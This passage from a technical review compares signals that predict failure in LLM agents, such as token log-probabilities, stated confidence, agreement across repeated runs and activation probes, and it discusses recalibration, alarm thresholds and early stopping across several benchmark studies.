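| GPT-4.1, retail | 0.580 | 0.575 | – |
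| GPT-4.1, telecom | 0.611 | 0.685 | – |
| Kimi K2.5, retail | 0.468 | 0.523 | – |
| Kimi K2.5, telecom | 0.664 | 0.580 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, airline | 0.600 | 0.462 | 0.735 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, retail | 0.553 | 0.440 | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, telecom | 0.649 | 0.507 | 0.691 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, airline | 0.568 | 0.663 | 0.725 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retail | 0.468 | 0.530 | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, telecom | 0.559 | 0.423 | 0.809 |
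| GPT-4.1 mini, airline | 0.538 | 0.290 | 0.742 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, retail | 0.617 | 0.577 | 0.689 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, telecom | 0.548 | 0.683 | 0.765 |

Token entropy was a weak signal of errors in both studies. Stated confidence was a better signal in five of the 13 settings but was less stable. For GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, stated confidence was usually higher in failed runs than in successful ones.

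### What TRACER adds to log-probabilities

TRACER gives each step the highest of four risk scores:

$$r_t = \max(U_t,\; \alpha D_{\text{repeat}},\; \beta D_{\text{tool}},\; \gamma D_{\text{user}})$$

$U_t$ is the average negative log-probability of selected tokens. $D_{\text{repeat}}$ is high when the agent repeats itself, $D_{\text{tool}}$ when a tool's output seems unrelated to the call, and $D_{\text{user}}$ when the customer's reply seems unrelated to the agent's message. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the relative weight of these signals. The score for the run combines the risk of its riskiest step with the average risk of its few riskiest steps.

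The repetition score can catch loops that log-probabilities would miss, because a stuck agent's messages are nearly identical. TRACER multiplies similarity in meaning by overlap in words to avoid flagging an agent that is reading out a list of flights, where the entries are similar in meaning but share fewer words.

Other choices are harder to defend for customer service. $U_t$ leaves out purely numeric tokens, so a wrong refund amount might not count, although Yeh and colleagues found more hallucinations among numbers than among any other type of word they compared. $D_{\text{tool}}$ compares the text of a call with the text of its result, which can differ greatly even when the tool works correctly.

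TRACER had the highest AUROC in all nine settings tested, but it is unclear how much the log-probabilities contributed. The published ablation (a test that removes parts of a method) separates the agent's signals from the customer's but doesn't isolate the log-probabilities. The method also has five adjustable parameters, and the airline domain has only 50 tasks for both choosing and testing their values.

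The comparison with other methods also needs some caution. In eight of the nine settings, semantic entropy beats the better of token entropy and stated confidence by an AUROC margin of 0.002 or 0.003. Separate measurements would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

Tayebati and colleagues also present TRACER as an early warning of failure. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score crossed its alarm threshold within the first 20% of the run in 97.3% of failed retail tasks, compared with 66.2% for semantic entropy. These percentages exclude successful runs, so an alarm that went off at the start of every run would score 100%. TRACER's AUROC on the retail tasks was 0.673, so a threshold low enough to catch almost every failure probably also flags many successful runs.

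### Scientific agents

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. For one of their three models, GPT-OSS-120B, they analysed the log-probability of the most likely token at each position.

The mean log-probability was −0.20 (a geometric mean probability of 82%) in domains where the agent follows a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. It was about −0.27 (76%) in three harder domains: identifying a molecule from its spectra, identifying ions in a solution, and planning how to synthesize a compound.

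The researchers then had agents start from part of an earlier successful run. In the domains with higher token confidence, one or two steps from that run raised the success rate above its usual level. In the harder domains, agents benefited only when they received nearly the whole solution. The researchers therefore link low token confidence to tasks where a little help doesn't improve success.

This evidence compares groups of domains, not individual runs. The groups differ in subject, tools and kind of text as well as difficulty, and chemical notation may be harder to predict than a simulation script. A difference of 0.07 between two group averages doesn't show that, within a domain, low log-probabilities identify the runs that fail.

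High confidence didn't indicate careful reasoning. The model was more confident in procedural domains, where the tasks were easier, but agents there more often gathered evidence and then ignored it. Across the models studied, they did so in 82% of the runs analysed in procedural domains, compared with 60% in domains that required testing hypotheses.

### Comparing the studies

The table lists the main results. ECE values marked "fitted" come from scores that the researchers had converted into probabilities using labelled runs, so they aren't comparable with the raw values.

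| Study | Models and tasks | Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Three Llama models, single tool calls | Product of token probabilities | – | 0.18–0.31 (smooth) |
| *Agentic Confidence Calibration* | GPT-4.1, four question sets | Mean over last step | 0.60–0.70 | 0.10–0.69 |
| *Agentic Confidence Calibration* | GPT-4.1, eight question sets | 48 features | 0.64–0.82 | 0.03–0.14 (fitted) |
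| Mammen and colleagues | Three coding models, Bash, SQL and Python | Mean token probability | 0.45–0.70 | 0.002–0.11 (fitted) |
| Mammen and colleagues | Same | 48 features | 0.58–0.80 | 0.02–0.11 (fitted) |
| Mammen and colleagues | Same | Action Representation Probe | 0.65–0.84 | 0.02–0.07 (fitted) |
| Oh and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, customer service | Mean negative log-probability | 0.47–0.65 | – |
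| Tayebati and colleagues | Two Gemini models and GPT-4.1 mini, customer service | Token entropy | 0.47–0.65 | – |
| Tayebati and colleagues | Same | TRACER | 0.67–0.81 | – |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, eight scientific domains | Mean log-probability by group | – | – |

The studies agree that a simple average of token probabilities over a run predicts success poorly, but they disagree about how poorly. The results vary partly with the type of task, and AUROCs tend to be higher for agents that look up facts than for agents that write code or serve customers. In question answering, the token probabilities often come from the answer itself, whereas in the other tasks agents mostly write commands, explanations and polite messages, only a few of which determine the result.

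Results for SAUP, the weighted combination of step scores, differ even more. Its developers reported AUROCs of at least 0.755 on question answering, but Tayebati and colleagues got between 0.428 and 0.673 when they applied it to customer service. They may have implemented it differently, but the original results can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of agent.

Researchers also disagree about whether stated confidence is a better signal than log-probabilities. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, last-step log-probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence on SimpleQA and GPQA, but slightly worse on Humanity's Last Exam. On customer-service tasks, the better signal varied by model and domain. These studies don't show that either signal is generally better.

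There is little research on how well token probabilities predict errors by web, computer-use and software-repair agents. The WebArena-Lite experiment with DeepConf tested how to choose actions, not whether a low score predicts failure. Duan and colleagues' Linux experiment came closer to testing this, because it measured how well scores separated successes from failures.

Existing benchmarks also make it hard to test warnings about individual steps. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four evaluate every turn, while 30 evaluate only the whole run. Those 30 include WebArena for websites, OSWorld for desktop computers and SWE-bench for software repair. Researchers can use them to test whether a logprob score predicts the final result, but would need new labels to test whether the score dropped at the step that went wrong.

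## Recalibration, thresholds and other warning signals

Several of the agent studies corrected the scale of a raw score by fitting a curve to labelled runs. Whether the corrected score is useful also depends on how often the agent fails and what happens after an alarm.

### Fitting a curve to a score

Temperature scaling fits a single number. For one confidence $c$, it divides the log-odds by $T$:

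$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves every confidence towards 50% but never past it. This was enough to calibrate some post-trained chat models, but not an agent that failed most of Humanity's Last Exam, because its average confidence had to fall below 50% to match its accuracy.

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

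$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a s + b$$

The score $s$ can be any number, such as a summed log-probability of −37, and the intercept can move all the forecasts below 50%. Both methods fit their parameters by minimising log loss on the labelled runs.

Isotonic regression, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied to this problem in 2002, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. It sorts the runs by score, and wherever a lower-scoring group succeeded more often than the next group up, it merges the two and gives both their combined success rate. Suppose eight runs, from lowest score to highest, end in failure, failure, success, failure, success, failure, success, success. The fitted probabilities are 0% for the first two runs, 50% for the middle four and 100% for the last two.

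The method's weakness is that it can base a forecast on very few runs, and those forecasts of 0% and 100% rest on two runs each. A success rate of 30% measured over 100 runs is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Platt scaling estimates little more than that rate and one slope, so about 100 runs can give a rough fit. Isotonic regression estimates a separate rate for each step of its staircase, so ten steps with the same nine-point uncertainty would take 1,000 runs. A common rule of thumb is to use it only with samples of about that size or larger, which few agent benchmarks provide.

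None of these curves can rank a successful run above a failed run that had a higher score. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope keep the order exactly. Isotonic regression can create ties. In the eight-run example, these ties raise AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 because three wrongly ordered pairs and one correctly ordered pair now count as half each. A better ranking requires more information about each run, such as the 48 features or the model's activations.

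Temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence, but only when a question has more than two options. For example, a model might give its four options 52%, 16%, 16% and 16% on one question, and 50%, 49%, 0.5% and 0.5% on another. At a temperature of 2, the top options fall to 38% and 46%, so the second answer now has the higher confidence.

### Temperatures for each token, and a network for each workflow

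In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave every token its own temperature. They argued that a single temperature fits language badly because answers and facts make up only a small part of a text. Their added layer reads the model's last internal state and predicts a temperature for the next token. They trained this layer with ordinary log loss where the model's top token was right, and toward an equal probability for every token where it was wrong.

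For Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU, a single temperature lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.298 to 0.270, and the adaptive version lowered it to 0.125. On TruthfulQA, the single temperature lowered ECE from 0.507 to 0.492, and the adaptive version lowered it to 0.197. The researchers fitted both methods to general instructions rather than to the test questions, which put the single temperature at a disadvantage. The adaptive version's Brier score on TruthfulQA was still 0.264, worse than the 0.218 from giving every answer a 32% chance of being correct, which was the model's accuracy.

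More recent work recalibrates the confidence of each agent in a team and then combines the results. Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, built four agents that prepare insurance data, model claims, review the work and explain it. For each agent, the system exponentiates the mean logprob and applies a calibration function estimated from validation runs. It then feeds the results into a Bayesian network that represents how each stage's chance of success depends on earlier stages. The network's last node gives the workflow a 99% chance of success if the modelling, its review and the explanation all succeed, and 1% otherwise.

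The evidence for this design is limited. With Llama 3.1 8B, nine of ten runs succeeded, but the network's average probability was 55%. With Llama 2 7B, eight of ten succeeded and the average was 73%. Ten runs are too few to judge calibration. A test with corrupted data is more informative. The Llama 2 system detected the errors in only 45% of the corrupted datasets, yet its average probability stayed at 73%.

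### Base rates and alarms

An alarm needs a threshold, and the failure rate determines how often its alarms are right. Take a threshold that catches half of all failures and wrongly flags 20% of successes. If a share $f$ of runs fail, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.5f}{0.5f + 0.2(1-f)}$$

| Runs that fail | Failures caught per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Alarms that are right |
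|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 40 | 91% |
| 30% | 150 | 140 | 52% |
| 5% | 25 | 190 | 12% |

The AUROC of this yes-or-no alarm is 0.65 in every row, near the upper end of what average token probabilities achieved on agents. At a failure rate of 5%, a threshold that catches half the failures can flag only 2.6% of successes if half its alarms are to be right. As an agent improves, a larger share of an unchanged detector's alarms will therefore be false.

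Recalibrated probabilities go out of date for the same reason. Suppose failures fall from 30% to 5% of runs, while scores keep the same distribution among successes and among failures. The log-odds of success then rise by $\ln(0.95/0.05) - \ln(0.70/0.30) = 2.10$ for every run, so a forecast of 50% should become 89%. Adding 2.10 to the Platt intercept corrects the forecasts. If the distributions also change, as they probably do when an agent moves to a different kind of task, correcting the forecasts requires new labelled runs.

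*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) shows the harm that false alarms do when logprobs are used to stop agents early. The method is meant to save energy on laptops that run agents locally. At each step, a set of decision trees predicts failure from the ten lowest token probabilities, the number of tokens and the overlap with the previous step.

Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 18.8% of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the monitor's AUROC was between 0.6 and 0.7 over the first ten steps. Stopping doubtful runs at step 5 cut the energy wasted on failures by 18% to 19% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. Even a weak score can be useful when so many runs fail. The monitor generally did better than thresholds on the latest step's minimum or mean logprob, though its length and overlap features may explain part of that advantage. For Qwen3-1.7B on web questions,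 the monitor was no better than chance.

Stopping a run that would have succeeded also wastes the energy already used on it. On one set of web questions, stopping too aggressively at steps 4 and 5 increased total waste.

### Why a good forecast may not prevent failure

A system can try to rescue a doubtful run instead of stopping it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a critic, a small language model trained to predict failure from an agent's steps. The critic doesn't use the agent's logprobs. Its AUROC was 0.94 on 1,372 held-out samples, though these came from only 21 tasks.

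When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tested each intervention with and without temperature scaling of the critic. The table gives success rates without intervention and with the best of the four variants.

| Tasks | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
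| HotpotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotpotQA, which the agents usually pass, intervening either left the success rate unchanged or lowered it by up to 26 points. On ALFWorld, where they nearly always fail, intervening raised it by at most 2.8 points.

Interventions rescue some failing runs and ruin some that would have succeeded. If $p$ is the agent's failure rate, $r$ the share of failures rescued and $d$ the share of successes ruined, the change in the success rate is

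$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Interventions raise the success rate only if $p > d/(r+d)$, where $p$ is the agent's failure rate without them, $r$ is the share of failures they rescue, and $d$ is the share of successes they ruin. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time, and the interventions rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes. The agent's failure rate was therefore above the break-even rate of 82%. For MiniMax-M2.1, the ratio of $d$ to $r$ was 7.3, which puts break-even at 88%, far above its failure rate on HotpotQA.

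The formula is an accounting identity, so it always holds for the runs used to calculate it. It makes a prediction only when researchers use pilot data to forecast results on further tasks, and Vasudev and colleagues tested such forecasts only on ALFWorld. With a success rate near 11%, a pass through the 50 pilot tasks contains only about five successes from which to estimate $d$. Some of the apparent rescues and losses would also occur if the agent simply ran twice, because its results vary between runs.

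Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, on runs that would otherwise have succeeded right away. Undoing a correct first answer could make the agent abandon it and start searching, which set off further interventions. Better prediction would have helped only a little. Intervening on HotpotQA only in runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 points, compared with 7 to 11 from running each task twice and always keeping the better result.

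Lin and colleagues draw the same distinction on theoretical grounds. They argue that the useful quantity is whether changing course now would alter the outcome, which a probability of failure doesn't measure.

### Asking the agent

Stated confidence requires no logprobs, only one short question each time. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had ten OpenAI and Claude models estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident. Their AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below its starting level, because their confidence also rose on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

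A second experiment shows how much the threshold matters. The models could accept or decline coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with half the jobs within their ability. After several jobs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective and cut its acceptances to about half. Its profits rose even though its AUROC, which measures how well it ranked the jobs, hadn't improved. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and earned about nothing.

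### Agreement across repeated runs

Differences in an agent's behavior across repeated attempts at a task may indicate uncertainty about how to do it. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. The best measure of disagreement for each model predicted whether its most common answer was wrong, with AUROCs from 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. Choosing the best measure for each model makes these figures slightly optimistic.

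Answering only when repeated runs agreed raised accuracy more than taking a majority vote. For three of the models, it gave an accuracy of 87% to 88% on the 54% to 62% of questions where three runs agreed, compared with 74% to 82% for single runs on all questions. Majority voting added at most two points. Neither method helped Gemini much, although it had the highest AUROC.

The method can't catch errors that an agent repeats, which made up 61% of Claude's errors in Mehta's data and 25% of Llama's. The signal also partly reflects task difficulty. Controlling for difficulty removed the link between agreement and accuracy for Claude, but not for the other three models.

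Measuring agreement requires several complete runs from the same starting state. Like UProp, it therefore doesn't suit tasks with steps that can't be undone, unless the agent can be run in a copy of the environment.

### Activation probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts an outcome from a model's internal activations. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes to stop three small open models early in TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated shop. In the first round, the probes' AUROC was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B on TextCraft. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, it was only 0.59 in the first round but passed 0.92 after a few more.

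The system checks each run in each of its first six rounds, and a successful run must pass every check. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, between 96% and 98% pass both, depending on how many of the same runs they both reject. The researchers therefore chose the six thresholds together. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, the system saved between 25% and 60% of generated tokens, depending on the model and environment.

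Guaranteeing that few successful runs are lost requires a lot of data. If all $n$ successful runs in a fresh sample survive, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true survival rate is $0.05^{1/n}$. Guaranteeing a survival rate of 98% at that confidence level therefore takes at least 149 successful runs, and 99% takes at least 299.

The first-round AUROCs combine easy and hard tasks, so they may largely reflect task difficulty. Probes also need access to the model's internals. *StopLoss* (2026) does not need this access because it predicts failure from short stretches of the agent's actions and observations.

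### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost in use | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probabilities, length and overlap | Logprobs | Almost none | 0.6–0.7 for 30B models, chance for a 1.7B model |
| Stated confidence | Text | One short question per check | 0.48–0.55 in Mehta's test, 0.63–0.89 in *GraphACM* |
| Agreement between runs | Text and a repeatable task | Two to nine more runs | 0.62–0.78 in Mehta's test, 0.64–0.96 in *GraphACM* |
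| Activation probe | Model internals | Little | Near chance to 0.86 in round 1, above 0.92 later at best |

The last three rows differ in task, model and definition of failure, so readers can't use the table to rank the signals. Studies that test several signals on the same tasks and models are better evidence.

Bouchard and Chauhan made the broadest such comparison, with five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. Agreement among runs was often the strongest signal. Self-assessment was the best signal that took little compute in most settings, while logprob scores depended heavily on how the researchers combined them across turns. No signal was reliable throughout, and many of the AUROCs were uncertain by about 0.10 either way. One form of self-assessment is also a logprob score, the probability the model assigns to "True" when it judges its own run.

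Mehta compared two signals, agreement and stated confidence, for three models on the same 100 questions. Agreement was clearly the better signal, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence.

In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order when they measured agreement by counting distinct action sequences, one of Mehta's measures. Across three models and three environments, the count had an average AUROC of 0.632, compared with 0.769 for stated confidence. The count treats two runs as different even if one only adds an extra step. Mehta got his best results for three of his four models from disagreement between final answers, not from this count.

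The *GraphACM* method compares only actions that runs take from the same situation. It averaged 0.811 and beat stated confidence in eight of nine settings. But the researchers labelled a task as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded, so these figures apply to tasks, not individual runs.

Ruan and colleagues used the same procedure to compare a probe on activations with a second monitor based on mean logprobs, token counts and error messages. With a target of keeping 95% of successes, the probe saved 42% of tokens and the second monitor saved 25% for Qwen2.5-7B on TextCraft. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the probe saved 42% and the second monitor saved 10%. Adding the second monitor's features to the probe did not improve the results. Mammen and colleagues also found activations to be a stronger signal than token probabilities on shared coding tasks.

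None of these experiments tests logprobs, stated confidence, agreement and activations together, and their results aren't directly comparable even when they share an environment. On WebShop, the probe predicted the outcomes of single runs by a 1.7-billion-parameter model with an AUROC above 0.92, while the *GraphACM* score predicted whole-task outcomes for larger models with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72.
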